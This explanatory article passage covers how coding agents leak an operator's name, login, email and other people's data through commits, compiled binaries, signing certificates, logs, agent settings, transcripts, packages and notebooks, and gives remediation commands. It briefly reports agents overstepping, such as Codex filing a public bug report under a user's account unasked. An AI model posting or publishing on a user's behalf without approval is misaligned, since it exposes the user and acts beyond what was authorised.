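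However, naming the agent doesn't require naming the operator. A line such as `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>` shows maintainers that an agent took part, but not who ran it. Knowing who the contributor is also doesn't establish what the agent did. In an example from Horikawa and colleagues, the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request of 8,770 added lines as likely AI-generated, while the contributor insisted on having used AI only for autocompletion. The contributor's account was visible, but the maintainer lacked a reliable record of the agent's part in the work, and a real name would not have supplied it.

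A project needs someone to answer for the code, and the agent's name isn't enough. Nobody at `noreply@anthropic.com` will explain or fix a strange change, and anyone can put that address on a commit because Git accepts any author. Maintainers need an account they can send questions to and, if necessary, block. A lasting pseudonym is usually enough. Mara could set graywren's name and no-reply address in her repository and leave Claude Code's trailer on. Maintainers would then know that an agent had worked on the change and whom to ask about it, without learning her real name.

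Vendors could make this easier by offering separate settings for whether the agent's name appears and which identity represents the operator. Complaints on Cursor's forum suggest demand for both, since some users want to remove the tool's name and others want to replace their own. Copilot's cloud agent currently combines the two by naming itself and the operator in every commit. Amp lets operators choose which identity represents them, where the workspace's administrator allows it.

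A project can still have reasonable grounds to ask for a real name. Someone who causes trouble under a pseudonym can abandon it and return under a new one, and coding agents make it easy to build a convincing history for the new account. A company may also need to know who holds the rights to code it ships. In either case, the project can require real names from contributors, and Mara can then decide whether to take part. She does not get that choice when an agent copies her name from an old settings file or a linked account.

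## File paths in compiled programs and debug symbols

Correct Git settings keep Mara Lind's name out of her commits, but her agent also builds a program for people to download. The compiler that turns source code into that program often records where each source file was on the disk. If the agent works in `/Users/mlind/projects/tool`, every absolute path (a full location starting from the root of the disk) that the compiler records contains Mara's login name.

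Compilers record file paths because developers need them to find faults. A debugger, which lets a developer pause a running program and inspect it, uses the paths to find the source code that matches the machine instructions. An assertion, which stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false, prints its own file and line number. After a crash on a user's computer, the developer can use the same data as the debugger to turn the memory addresses in the crash report into file names and line numbers.

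Developers don't need the part of the path that names a person; "src/main.c, line 40" would usually be just as helpful. The rest of the path is included because the build tool passes full paths to the compiler, or because the compiler adds the folder it is running in.

### The PDB path in Windows programs

Microsoft's compilers usually put debug symbols in a separate file called a PDB (program database). The program contains a short record that tells a debugger where to find that file. According to *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details* (Miller, 2019), the record consists of the letters RSDS, a 16-byte identifier, a four-byte revision counter and the PDB's path, which ends with a zero byte. *PE files and debug info* (Stevens, 2017) notes that the PDB contains the same identifier, so the two files can be matched.

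The path is often complete. If Mara's agent built the tool on a Windows machine, the record might contain:

```
C:\Users\mlind\projects\tool\Release\tool.pdb
```

Reading it takes no special skill. Stevens finds such paths by searching the program for the text ".pdb".

The path is in the program itself, so leaving the PDB out of the download doesn't remove it. A release build doesn't reliably remove it either, since many of the paths that Miller lists run through a folder called "Release". Publishing the PDB as well reveals more, because it contains the paths of the source files. Miller's team once found PDBs in a GitHub account used by APT31, a hacking group, and could read the full folder structure of the group's source code from them.

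### DWARF data on Linux and macOS

Compilers on Linux and macOS write debug data in a format called DWARF. For each source file they compile, it includes the file's name and the compilation directory, which is the folder the compiler ran in. For one of Mara's files, a tool that prints DWARF data might show:

```
DW_TAG_compile_unit
  DW_AT_name      ("/Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/main.c")
  DW_AT_comp_dir  ("/Users/mlind/projects/tool/build")
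```

On Linux, the debug data normally ends up in the program. On a Mac, it stays in the object files, the intermediate files that the compiler produces from each source file. When the linker joins these files into a program, it adds a list of their paths instead of the data. The developer can also collect the data in a separate `.dSYM` bundle, which is as revealing as a PDB.

Stripping a program deletes the debug data and symbol names that it can run without, including the DWARF entries and the linker's list. Many developers do this before a release to make the file smaller.

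### Paths that stripping leaves behind

Other paths are stored in the program's own strings. In C and C++, the compiler replaces `__FILE__` with the path of the current source file, and programmers use it in error messages and assertions. McRae explains in a change for Arch Linux that build tools such as CMake pass absolute paths to the compiler, so a program that uses `assert()` can contain the location of its source folder.

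Rust has an equivalent, `file!()`. According to *3127 trim paths*, the design document for Rust's path-cleaning feature, `file!()` also supplies the paths in panic messages, which a program prints when it stops on an unrecoverable error. Mara's own files would usually appear in these messages as `src/main.rs`, because Cargo, Rust's build tool, normally runs the compiler from the project's top folder. But Cargo keeps downloaded packages in the user's home folder, so panic messages from those packages can contain `/Users/mlind/.cargo/registry/`, which reveals Mara's login name even though neither she nor her agent wrote the packages' code.

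Go programs carry a table of their functions, source files and line numbers, which they use to print a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to an error. Programs for Microsoft's .NET platform take the file paths in their stack traces from the PDB, if it is present. The .NET program itself can still contain a path, because some logging code uses `CallerFilePath`, a marker that the compiler replaces with the full path of the calling file.

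A stripping tool has to leave all of these alone. It can't tell `__FILE__` text apart from other text the program might print, and a Go program can't run properly without its table.

### Mara Lind's program before and after

Suppose the tool is written in C, and the agent builds it on Mara's Mac with CMake and with debug data turned on. One error message in `main.c` uses `__FILE__`. The command `strings - tool | grep mlind` lists every piece of readable text in the program that contains her login name. The output would look roughly like this:

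```
/Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/main.c
/Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/
/Users/mlind/projects/tool/build/CMakeFiles/tool.dir/src/main.c.o
```

The path ending in `main.c` is part of the error message. The linker added the other two so that the debugger can find the source folder and the object file.

After `strip tool`, the same search finds only the error message:

```
/Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/main.c
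```

Path remapping replaces the start of each recorded path with something neutral. If the agent rebuilds the program with the compiler option `-ffile-prefix-map=/Users/mlind/projects/tool=.` and doesn't strip it, the error message contains `./src/main.c`, but the search still finds one line:

```
/Users/mlind/projects/tool/build/CMakeFiles/tool.dir/src/main.c.o
```

The linker wrote this path, and the compiler's option doesn't affect the linker. If the agent remaps the paths and then strips the program, the search finds nothing.

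An empty result is good evidence but not proof, because a plain `strings` search misses compressed data and .NET text constants, which use two bytes per character. The agent should also search for Mara's real name, her email address and the name of her laptop.

### What analysts have found in recorded paths

The best-known evidence comes from researchers trying to identify who wrote malicious software (malware). Miller, who worked at the security company FireEye, surveyed about 2,200 named malware families and a couple of million uncategorised programs, including every sample the company had from 51 hacking groups. About 5% of the malware contained a PDB path. FireEye reports that such paths helped it identify individual attackers, as well as testers whom companies had hired to attack their systems, though Miller gives no details of these cases.

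Some of the groups in the survey were usually careful. APT29, which Miller calls one of the better groups at staying quiet, left a few paths across thousands of pieces of malware. One path included the desktop folder of a user called "developer", which didn't reveal the person's name.

In a follow-up, *Definitive Dossier of Devilish Debug Details*, Berninger (2019) started with over 200,000 samples and kept one for each distinct path, which left around 50,000. He used these to train a program to recognise malware from its PDB path alone. At best, half of the files it flagged were malicious. The paths revealed more about the people who built the programs. From a single example, Berninger could read the builder's user name, the project's location on the desktop, and the name of its folder. He had to replace user names with a placeholder before the analysis because each one would otherwise have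 counted as a separate term.

Ordinary software contains these paths too. The security blog Hexacorn examined mostly harmless Windows files from 2000 to 2019 and reported about 1,000 different user names under `c:\users` alone (*PDB Goodness*). Some were plainly test accounts, but many looked like the names of people from various countries. A later Hexacorn post, *PDBs… from the the good sauce…*, counted how often each account appeared in a collection rich in drivers and installers. The most frequent account, apparently a person's name, appeared 40,752 times, and a variant of it included the name of a company network. Hexacorn took this as a sign that the collection was lopsided, but it also means the developer's name has probably reached a great many computers.

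Both figures concern Windows and predate today's coding agents, and neither gives a rate for software in general. Malware authors have unusually strong reasons to hide, so the 5% could be too low for other programs. Hexacorn gives no total number of programs or developers to compare with its 1,000 names. Still, those names appeared in finished products from established hardware companies, which presumably had people checking their releases. An agent that runs the same compilers with the same defaults will produce the same paths, and its operator may never look at the build settings.

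A recorded path doesn't prove who built a program. Miller shows how an ordinary Visual Studio setting can put a false path into the RSDS record, and suggests that attackers could use this to imitate a company's build server or another group.

### Remapping paths in each toolchain

The table gives a setting for Mara's project in each of the common toolchains. These settings are safer in the project's build files than in the agent's instructions, because there they apply to every build, even when someone else runs it or the agent omits them.

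| Toolchain | Setting | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| GCC and Clang | `-ffile-prefix-map=/Users/mlind/projects/tool=.` | Paths outside that folder, and paths that the linker adds |
| Microsoft C and C++ | `/PDBALTPATH:%_PDB%` (for the linker) | Text from `__FILE__`, and source paths in the PDB |
| Go | `go build -trimpath` | The module's own name, and the commit identifier |
| Rust, from Cargo 1.101 | `trim-paths = "object"` in the release profile | Paths in compiler messages and in C code that a package builds |
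| .NET | `<PathMap>$(MSBuildProjectDirectory)=/_/</PathMap>` | Paths outside the project's folder |

GCC and Clang have several options with similar names for replacing paths, and choosing the wrong one leaves some paths in place. The older `-fdebug-prefix-map` changes only debug data. Kolpackov (2017), in *[PATCH] Ability to remap file names in __FILE__, etc (PR other/70268)*, proposed `-fmacro-prefix-map` for paths that come from `__FILE__`, and `-ffile-prefix-map` to cover both. The combined option has been available since GCC 8 and Clang 10, according to Đoàn (2023), in *environment*, a change to the build scripts of Void Linux. In GCC it also covers profiling data, which has a separate list of replacements in *Implementation of file prefix remapping support*, a file in the compiler's source code.

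Large projects have made this mistake. A change to *kbuild*, the Linux kernel's build system, replaced `-fmacro-prefix-map` with the combined option because the narrower one had left paths in the debug data. In April 2025, Raj (2025) replaced `-fdebug-prefix-map` with the combined option in *bitbake.conf* for Yocto, a system for building custom versions of Linux, because Clang was still writing absolute paths for certain small functions that it generates from C++ templates. An agent that copies its build options from an old project could easily bring back one of the narrower options.

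The replacement also works only if the recorded path begins with exactly the text in the option. If Mara's project folder is a symbolic link (an alias for a folder elsewhere on the disk), the path the compiler uses may not match. GCC's `-fcanon-prefix-map` handles this by finding the real location first, as MaskRay explains, but Clang doesn't support it. If a project already passes relative paths to the compiler, MaskRay's *DWARF in reproducible builds* (2022) recommends the simpler `-fdebug-compilation-dir=.`, which records the compilation directory as a dot.

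**Microsoft C and C++.** The linker option `/PDBALTPATH` sets the path in the RSDS record. Setting it to `%_PDB%` records only the PDB's file name, such as `tool.pdb`, without its folder. Miller notes that native Windows programs also typically record only the file name, because Microsoft offers many of the PDBs on a public server. The option doesn't change the text from `__FILE__` or the PDB itself, which should stay off the download page. The compiler writes `__FILE__` as a full path when `/FC` is on, so Mara's agent should turn `/FC` off and pass relative paths, or build in a neutral folder.

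Go's `-trimpath` build option makes recorded paths start with the name of the module (Go's term for a project with its own name and version) instead of a folder on the disk. Mara's main file would become `github.com/graywren/tool/main.go`. The module name comes from the project's `go.mod` file, so if she started the project as `github.com/maralind/tool` and never changed it, the program would still contain "maralind". The option is off by default. Setting the environment variable `GOFLAGS=-trimpath` turns it on for every build in the agent's session.

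**Rust.** Cargo's `trim-paths` setting was long experimental and worked only in nightly versions. The Cargo source code that Rust published in early December 2026 marks the setting as stable from release 1.101, and the beta edition of Rust's *Unstable Features* no longer lists it. Version 1.101 should arrive around 24 December, since Rust's *Changelog* dates Cargo 1.95 to 16 April 2026 and a new release comes out every six weeks.

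Operators still have to turn it on. The original design would have made path cleaning the default for release builds, but in Rust's *profiles.rs* the default is "none" for every kind of build. To turn it on for releases, Mara's agent can add these lines to the project's `Cargo.toml`:

```
[profile.release]
trim-paths = "object"
```

Rust's *trim_paths.rs* lists the replacements. Cargo replaces the path to the project's own folder with a dot, the path to a downloaded package with `/cargo/registry/` and an identifier, and the path to the build output folder with `/cargo/build-dir`. The path to a package that Mara keeps elsewhere on her disk becomes `/cargo/deps/` followed by the package's name and version. The value "object" replaces paths in the compiled files, while "all" also replaces them in the compiler's messages, which matters if the agent saves a build log (see the next section).

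When debug data is on, the feature also makes Cargo write an extra file next to the program, such as `tool.trim-paths.json`, which lists the original paths and their replacements. Debuggers need this file to find the source code, and Urgau's *Add nightly-only support for Cargo unremap trim-paths files in `rust-lldb`* describes how one of Rust's debuggers can use it. An agent that uploads the whole output folder would publish `/Users/mlind/projects/tool` in plain text, even though the path has been removed from the program itself. Release builds don't produce the file by default because debug data is off, but a developer who turns debug data on to get better crash reports will also get the file.

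Until version 1.101 is released, operators can pass `--remap-path-prefix=/Users/mlind=/build` to the Rust compiler through the environment variable `RUSTFLAGS`. Urgau, in *Stabilize `--remap-path-prefix` in rustdoc*, calls this remapping a "best effort", so the agent should still search the finished program for the original path. Neither method changes text that the build copies into the program from environment variables such as `CARGO_MANIFEST_DIR`, which contains the package's full path.

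In .NET, the `PathMap` property changes the source paths in the PDB, the path to the PDB stored in the program, and the paths that `CallerFilePath` inserts. It covers only the folders it names, so code that a build tool generates elsewhere in Mara's home folder needs its own entry. Build servers often set `ContinuousIntegrationBuild` to true instead, which makes the .NET tools choose neutral paths.

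### Building in a neutral place

Remapping has to catch every path, so it is often simpler to build where no path is revealing. A container is an isolated environment with its own file system and user accounts. If Mara's agent builds in one, as the user "builder" and in the folder `/src`, the compiler records `/src/main.c` and has no path containing "mlind" to record. This works for all the toolchains above, and it covers paths that the linker or a third-party build script adds.

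A program built in a container can still contain paths from the laptop, for two reasons. Some setups put the project at the same path in the container as on the laptop, so the compiler still records `/Users/mlind/projects/tool`. And if the agent has already built the tool on the laptop, the project folder may contain old object files, which the new build could reuse along with the paths inside them. A fresh clone of the repository in the container avoids both problems.

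Cloud agents and build servers already work in directories that don't contain the operator's login name. Miller's examples from legitimate companies contain paths such as `C:\TeamCity\BuildAgent\work\`, which identify the build software but not a person. Folder names elsewhere in the path can still reveal an unannounced product or a client.

Many projects avoid recorded paths because they want reproducible builds, a goal unrelated to privacy. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Users can then check that a download came from the published code and that nobody has tampered with it. A program that contains `/Users/mlind` can't be reproduced on anyone else's machine. The changes to the Linux kernel, Yocto and Void Linux all mention reproducibility, and none mentions the developer's name. Void Linux also wanted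 to reuse earlier compilation results more often.

Mara can use the same idea as a check by having her agent build the tool twice, in differently named folders and under different user accounts, and compare the results. If the two files are identical, neither can contain its own folder or user name. Many projects would fail at first for harmless reasons, such as a time stamp in the program. MaskRay calls independence from the folder's name "often a stretch goal" for a build system, because absolute paths appear in many builds that use autotools, a common set of build tools on Linux, and in those that CMake prepares for the build tool Ninja. A small tool like Mara's should still be able to achieve this independence with path remapping and stripping.

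### The commit identifier in the program

A program that contains no file paths can still lead back to its author through Git. Many build tools embed the current commit's hash in the program so that developers can tell which version a user has. Go does this by default when it builds inside a Git repository, and `go version -m tool` prints the hash and the commit's time. Recent versions of the .NET tools add the hash to the program's version text.

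Although the hash contains no readable name, anyone can look up the commit if it is public and read the author's name and email address. On GitHub, this takes only the `.patch` ending described earlier. If Mara's agent made that commit under her global settings, a stranger could get from the downloaded program to `mara.lind@example.com` in two steps. The stamp also connects copies of the program that she distributes elsewhere, perhaps under another name, to graywren's repository.

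Building with `-buildvcs=false` removes Go's stamp, which `-trimpath` leaves in place. In .NET, the property to turn off is `IncludeSourceRevisionInInformationalVersion`. Usually it makes more sense to keep the stamp, which is useful when a user reports a fault, and correct the commit's author line before publishing the program. If Mara publishes first and then rewrites the commit to remove her address, the corrected commit has a new hash, but every copy of the program already published still contains the old one. Anyone who can still find the old commit can read the address (see the section on removing an identity).

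### The legal name in a signing certificate

Windows and macOS warn users about downloaded programs from unknown developers. To avoid the warnings, a developer signs the program with a certificate, a digital document in which a certificate company or Apple confirms who the developer is. The signature includes the certificate, so everyone who downloads the program gets a copy. For an individual, the certificate normally contains the person's legal name. If Mara signed the Mac version with a certificate from her personal Apple developer account, the command `codesign -dvv tool` would print a line such as:

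```
Authority=Developer ID Application: Mara Lind (A1B2C3D4E5)
```

The only way to remove the name is to remove the signature, since no compiler setting will do it. Unlike a recorded path, the name is included deliberately, because the certificate is meant to show users who is responsible for the program. It becomes a leak when the agent signs the program without Mara having decided that it should. This can happen because Apple's development tools can choose a certificate from the operator's keychain, the Mac's store of passwords and keys, and a build script from one of her other projects may already contain the signing command.

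Mara could release the program without a personal signature and explain the resulting warning to her users, which would lose her some of their trust. She could also publish through a project or distributor that signs with its own certificate, or set up a company and sign in its name, although company registers are public in many countries. If she wants to use only "graywren", the most reliable precaution is to build where the agent can't reach her certificate, such as in a container that holds only the source code and the compiler.

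## Names and paths in logs, settings files and packages

Compilers embed file paths in binaries, but many other tools write them to plain text files. Mara Lind's agent creates these files when it runs tests, lists the software her project needs, or saves her permission to run a command. Anyone can search them for "mlind", but they can still end up in a public repository or package because hardly anyone thinks of them as part of the release.

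### Logs and test reports

Test tools and crashing programs print paths so that a developer can find the faulty line. If Mara's project had tests in Python, a log from her laptop might contain:

```
rootdir: /Users/mlind/projects/tool
File "/Users/mlind/projects/tool/cli.py", line 40, in main
```

The first line comes from pytest, a common test tool, and the second from a Python stack trace. Pytest can also write an XML report for build servers, with the computer's name in a `hostname` field. A log can identify her even without a path. The command `ls -l` prints the owner's login name beside every file, so a saved folder listing could contain "mlind" on each line.

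A log can become public without entering a commit, as happened when Codex filed a bug report under Nikola Balić's account. According to Balić, the report included serial logs from both his failing firmware and a working example. The agent posted it with one command, `gh issue create`, and GitHub's command-line tool showed no preview. When the project's maintainer asked Balić whether he had solved the problem, he had to explain that he hadn't written the report. The paths in the report probably revealed little about him because the agent was working in a virtual machine. On an ordinary laptop, they could have included his login name.

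Balić wants agents to prepare such reports as drafts and leave the posting to a person. Mara's agent could also replace her home folder in the log before anyone sees it:

```
pytest 2>&1 | sed "s|$HOME|~|g" > test.log
```

Replacing the home directory with `~` turns `/Users/mlind/projects/tool` into `~/projects/tool` but leaves the laptop's name and any email address in place. Running the tests in a container with neutral names is more thorough.

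### Environment and dependency files

Conda, a package manager popular with scientists, can export a list of installed software so that others can recreate the same environment. The output of `conda env export` has long ended with the environment's location on the disk:

```
prefix: /Users/mlind/miniconda3/envs/tool
```

Other people don't need this line, and the agent can delete it. The file works either way, so nobody is likely to complain that the line is there.

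Python's own package manager, pip, has a similar problem with software installed from a local folder. Its `pip freeze` command can produce an entry such as:

```
helper @ file:///Users/mlind/projects/helper
```

A `file://` path in a Python requirements file is relatively easy to notice, since installation fails on any computer without that folder. Some of these paths come from the package builder's machine and reveal nothing about the operator. The command `pip list --format=freeze` lists names and versions without the locations.

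JavaScript build tools often produce source maps, files that link the compressed code in a release to the original source. A map usually contains relative paths, but some build settings produce full ones:

```
"sources": ["file:///Users/mlind/projects/tool/src/index.ts"]
```

A source map can also include the whole original source, with its comments, in the `sourcesContent` field. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes security checks for AI-generated code, traces the leak of Claude Code's own source to this feature. The build settings turned source maps on, and no rule kept them out of the published package. The maps contained the addresses of internal databases.

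Sometimes the name is in the file's path. Apple's Xcode keeps personal settings in a folder named after the user, such as `mlind.xcuserdatad`. A search of the files' contents would miss that name, so the agent should run both `git grep mlind` and `git ls-files | grep mlind` before it pushes.

### Author entries from project templates

A manifest is the file that gives a package's name, version and dependencies, and often its author. Some tools fill in the author from Git's settings when they create the file. Poetry, a Python project manager, does so in `poetry init`, and the newer tool uv does so when it sets up a project as a package. With Mara's global settings, the result would be roughly:

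```
authors = [{ name = "Mara Lind", email = "mara.lind@example.com" }]
```

The build copies the manifest's author entry into the package's metadata, and the Python Package Index displays it on the project's page. If the manifest contains the private address, the address is published even when the commits have the correct author fields. With uv, the option `--author-from none` leaves the entry out. With Poetry, the agent can set graywren's identity in the repository first or pass it with `--author`.

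Older advice about other tools is out of date or wrong. Rust's `cargo new` used to copy the name and email address from Git but stopped in 2021. The JavaScript command `npm init` takes the author from npm's own settings, which are empty by default. But npm's registry normally shows the email address of each account that can publish a package, whatever the manifest contains, so Mara would need a separate address for graywren's npm account.

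Licences and file headers can contain a name too. The widely used MIT licence begins with a copyright line, and an agent asked to add one has to put somebody's name there:

```
Copyright (c) 2026 Mara Lind
```

Xcode adds a "Created by" line to new source files, with the full name from the Mac's user account. An agent that writes the files directly doesn't use that template, but it could copy the header from a neighbouring file, as Cursor's agent reportedly did with old co-author trailers. Mara can avoid both problems by telling the agent, before it creates the project, which name to use.

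### The agent's settings

Claude Code asks before it runs many shell commands, and the operator can approve one permanently. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code saves that approval in `.claude/settings.local.json`, normally inside the project. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* reports that the saved entry contains the exact command, including any password or address in it. If Mara had permanently approved a commit command like the one in the July report, her file might contain:

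```
"Bash(git -c user.email=mara.lind@example.com commit -m 'Add options')"
```

Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* shows that the settings can also list extra folders the agent may use. A folder's name can reveal a client or an employer. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a user describes finding passwords and access keys in commands saved in a file that was being copied between several machines.

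To keep its local settings file out of commits, Claude Code adds the file to the operator's global Git excludes, a personal list of files that Git ignores in every repository. It does this when it first writes the file in a repository that doesn't already ignore it, so a file the operator created by hand isn't covered until Claude Code writes to it. Excluding the file has no effect if Git already tracks it. Claude Code also reads `.claude/settings.json`, which teams are supposed to commit, and any personal path in that file is published with it.

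Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 52,000 files under `.claude/settings` in public repositories in the April 2026 snapshot. They counted each edited version separately, so the number of projects is lower. Many may be the shared kind of settings file that teams publish on purpose, and nobody checked how many contain personal data.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined the permissions in 2,660 public repositories with agent configurations and found 67 (2.5%) whose settings let an agent run a broad class of commands, such as any Python program. They were looking for security problems and didn't search for names or home folders. A narrow permission is more secure than a broad one, but it can reveal more about the operator because it contains more of the original command. `Bash(python:*)` reveals almost nothing about Mara, while permission to run one script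 can include its full path. She can avoid this by writing the narrow rule herself with a relative path.

People were publishing their personal settings long before coding agents. Dotfiles are configuration files whose names begin with a dot, and many developers share theirs in a repository to show off their setup or to make a new computer easier to configure. In *Connecting the .dotfiles* (2023), Jungwirth, Saha and colleagues searched 124,230 such repositories on GitHub, including their history. They found potentially sensitive information in 73.6% of them, most often email addresses, of which they counted 1.2 million. They counted even the versions of installed software as potentially sensitive, and some owners surely meant to publish their addresses. Still, 28,587 of the repositories contained a `.gitconfig` file, where Git usually keeps the user's global name and email.

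The researchers also surveyed 1,650 repository owners, most of whom were confident they knew what their files contained. After hearing about the findings, most said they would take some action and keep sharing, while only 2.2% planned to delete their repository or make it private.

Agent settings now also appear in dotfiles repositories, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Claude Code by default keeps its session history in `.claude` in the operator's home folder, so an agent that backs up all of `.claude` to a public repository would publish past conversations along with the permission settings.

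### Saved session transcripts

A transcript of an agent's session contains the operator's instructions, the agent's replies, and the output of the commands it ran, so it can contain almost any of the traces described so far. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) distinguish passwords and keys from details that identify a person or a machine, such as paths, host names and email addresses. They point out that a scanner built to find credentials can miss a revealing file name.

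Some developers publish transcripts deliberately. Entire makes a tool that saves agent sessions in the project's own Git repository and links them to commits. It pushes them by default, and if the repository is public, so are the transcripts. One entry from Mara's laptop might begin like this:

```
{"type":"user","cwd":"/Users/mlind/projects/tool", ...
```

Entire removes credentials it recognises before saving a transcript, but according to its documentation, it skips `cwd` (the current working directory) and other path fields to avoid false alarms. A separate filter for personal data, such as email addresses, is off by default. Even with that filter on, Mara could still publish "mlind" in every `cwd` entry. She can set `push_sessions` to false to keep the transcripts on her laptop, or store them in a separate private repository.

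For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories that use Entire. The developers had chosen to log their sessions, so a public transcript isn't a leak in itself, though they may not have known everything it contained. Before releasing the dataset, the researchers removed names, email addresses, phone numbers and credentials from the prompts and responses. They don't report how many sessions contained any of these. They cleaned only their copy, so the developers' repositories presumably still contain the originals.

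The logs of GitHub's cloud agent can be public too. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a dataset of 635,886 sessions from public repositories. Its creators downloaded the logs through an undocumented part of GitHub's Copilot service and treated them as publicly available data. An operator who gives Copilot a task in a public repository should assume that strangers can read the instructions. Most paths in these logs probably come from GitHub's machines, so a name that the operator types into the instructions is likely the greater risk.

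Hiding personal details from the model may not keep them out of the files an agent publishes. Xia and Park's system, which is meant to keep such details from the model's provider, replaces them with placeholders before sending the text. In tests on synthetic transcripts, it removed every path component that Xia and Park had marked as sensitive. Agents using it completed 89.5% to 100% of 200 test tasks, depending on the model, compared with 2.5% when a simpler filter replaced the same details with generic labels. But the system restores the real values when the agent runs a command on the operator's machine, so a file that the agent writes there could contain "mlind" again.

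### How agents add to the risk

People have long committed logs and settings files by mistake. There are good reasons to think agents do it more often, but some are better supported than others.

SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, classified 10.5% of about two million tool calls by coding agents as Git or GitHub commands. These were among the most common last steps before an agent replied to the user. An agent that stages a whole folder with `git add -A` includes every new log and report that Git doesn't ignore. Staging whole folders is convenient and probably common, but the published figures don't separate it from staging chosen files.

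The claim that coding agents save output as proof is mostly an inference. In one case, Balić's agent published logs to support a bug report. An operator who asks for evidence that the tests passed may well get a log file in the next commit, but no one seems to have counted log files committed for this reason.

The evidence for manifests consists of individual reports, like the one mentioned earlier of an account's email address in a package's author entry. An agent could plausibly create a manifest unasked and accept the template's author, since many tools need a manifest before they can build anything. *VibeGuard* makes the related argument that AI assistants write, on request, the files that control what goes into a package, but don't update them when the project gains new kinds of files.

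*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds no benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic development conditions, so better figures may take some time. The paper adds that agents can disclose secrets in temporary output that nobody saves, which a later scan of the repository would miss.

### Ignored files in packages

A package can contain personal details that its repository doesn't. Packaging tools often collect files from the disk, including files that Git ignores. npm starts with nearly everything in the project's folder and leaves out what the project's `.npmignore` file lists. If there is no such file, it uses `.gitignore` instead. npm's documented rules don't include the operator's global Git excludes, where Claude Code lists its local settings file. So npm could publish Mara's saved commands even though Git would keep them out of a commit.

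Lakera, which sells AI security products, monitored about 46,500 new or updated npm packages and found `.claude/settings.local.json` in 428 of them, or 0.9%. The share among Claude Code users must be higher, since the total includes packages by people who don't use it. About one in thirteen of the files (33) contained credentials, and a single entry in one included a username, password and email address. SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026) reported the same problem in April, crediting researchers at the security company Check Point.

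Lakera counted credentials, so its figures don't show how many of the other files contained a login name or a private address. Some probably did, because developers often approve commands that include full paths.

Lakera recommends adding `.claude/` to `.npmignore`. This works if the project already has that file. If the agent creates it for the purpose, npm stops using `.gitignore` in that folder, and logs or other files that used to stay out can enter the package. The agent would have to copy the old rules across as well. A list of what to include is safer, and `package.json` has a field for it:

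```
"files": ["dist/**/*.js"]
```

npm then packs the JavaScript files in `dist`, along with a few files that it always includes, such as the manifest, the readme and the licence. Source maps stay out because their names end in `.map`.

Whatever the rules are, the agent should list the package's contents before publishing it:

| Package | Command |
|---|---|
| npm | `npm pack --dry-run` |
| Rust | `cargo package --list` |
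| Python wheel (the ready-to-install form) | `unzip -l dist/*.whl` |
| Python source archive | `tar -tvf dist/*.tar.gz` |

These commands show file names but not the files' contents. To check the contents, the agent can build the package, unpack it in an empty folder, and run `grep -r mlind .` there, then repeat the search for Mara's real name and email address.

A tar archive records the owner of each file, so an ordinary `tar` command on Mara's laptop would add the name "mlind" even if no file contained it. The `-v` in the last command of the table shows the owner's name. npm leaves this name out of its packages, but some Python build tools may not. When the agent runs `tar` itself, the `--numeric-owner` option omits the name.

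`git archive` is usually a better choice for a source download. It packs only committed files and lists their owner as "root". It also normally stores the commit's hash in the archive, so the commit's author line has to be correct before archiving.

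## Data and paths in saved notebook outputs

Mara Lind's release also includes a notebook that demonstrates her tool. People use notebooks to show results, so the file contains whatever the code printed or drew when it last ran. That can include her login name and data about people who have nothing to do with her software.

### The notebook file

A Jupyter notebook, the most common kind, is a JSON text file whose name ends in `.ipynb`. JSON arranges data in named fields and lists. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* lists four top-level fields: two for the format's version, one for metadata about the whole notebook, and one for the cells.

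A cell is a block of code or text. Every cell has its own metadata and a source, which is what someone typed. A code cell also has a list of outputs and a number that shows when it ran relative to the others. Text cells, which use the Markdown format, can have images attached.

A notebook's metadata can identify someone even if its outputs are harmless. It can include a list of authors, and it usually includes the name of the kernel, the process that runs the code. Some people name a kernel after a client or an unannounced project. Some editors also store when each cell started and finished.

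Reviewers can easily miss data and paths in saved outputs. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025), a study of bugs and changes in notebooks, found that ordinary Git comparisons can't properly isolate changes, partly because the outputs and metadata share a file with the code. A comparison can show one new line of code among hundreds of changed lines of encoded images.

### What each type of output can hold

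Jupyter defines four types of output. The simplest, `stream`, is printed text, including warnings. A Python warning normally starts with the full path of the file that caused it, so a harmless notice about an outdated function can publish Mara's login name:

```
/Users/mlind/miniconda3/envs/tool/lib/python3.13/site-packages/helper/io.py:88: FutureWarning: ...
```

An `execute_result` is the value of a cell's last line, often a table. A `display_data` output is something the code displays explicitly, such as a plot. Both can hold several versions of the same content. The Python library pandas supplies a table as both HTML and plain text, so an agent that deletes a name from only one version leaves it in the other.

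Plots are usually images, which the file stores as long strings of letters and digits. If a chart has customers' names along its axis, any reader can see them, but a text search of the file won't find them. Interactive charts made with libraries such as Plotly store the data behind the chart, so if pointing at a dot shows a name, a plot of 5,000 dots may contain 5,000 names.

The fourth type, `error`, holds the error's name, its message and a traceback (Python's term for a stack trace). Tracebacks in notebooks also show a few lines of code around each call, so if an error occurs inside a private module, the published notebook can include some of that module's code.

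Some notebook programs save the current state of widgets, such as sliders and text boxes, in the notebook's metadata, separately from the outputs. If Mara had typed an email address into a text box, the address could still be in the metadata after she cleared every cell's output.

### Mara Lind's notebook

Suppose the agent wants realistic data for the demonstration and finds a customer list from one of Mara's paid jobs. The first cell shows the top of the list. Shortened slightly, the saved cell looks like this (the arrows mark personal data and are not part of the file):

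```
{
  "cell_type": "code",
  "execution_count": 1,
  "metadata": {},
  "source": [
    "customers = pd.read_csv(\"customers.csv\")\n",
    "customers.head(2)"
  ],
  "outputs": [{
    "output_type": "execute_result",
    "execution_count": 1,
    "metadata": {},
    "data": {
      "text/html": ["... <td>Ines Duarte</td> ..."],           <-- customer
      "text/plain": [
        "          name                    email  balance\n",
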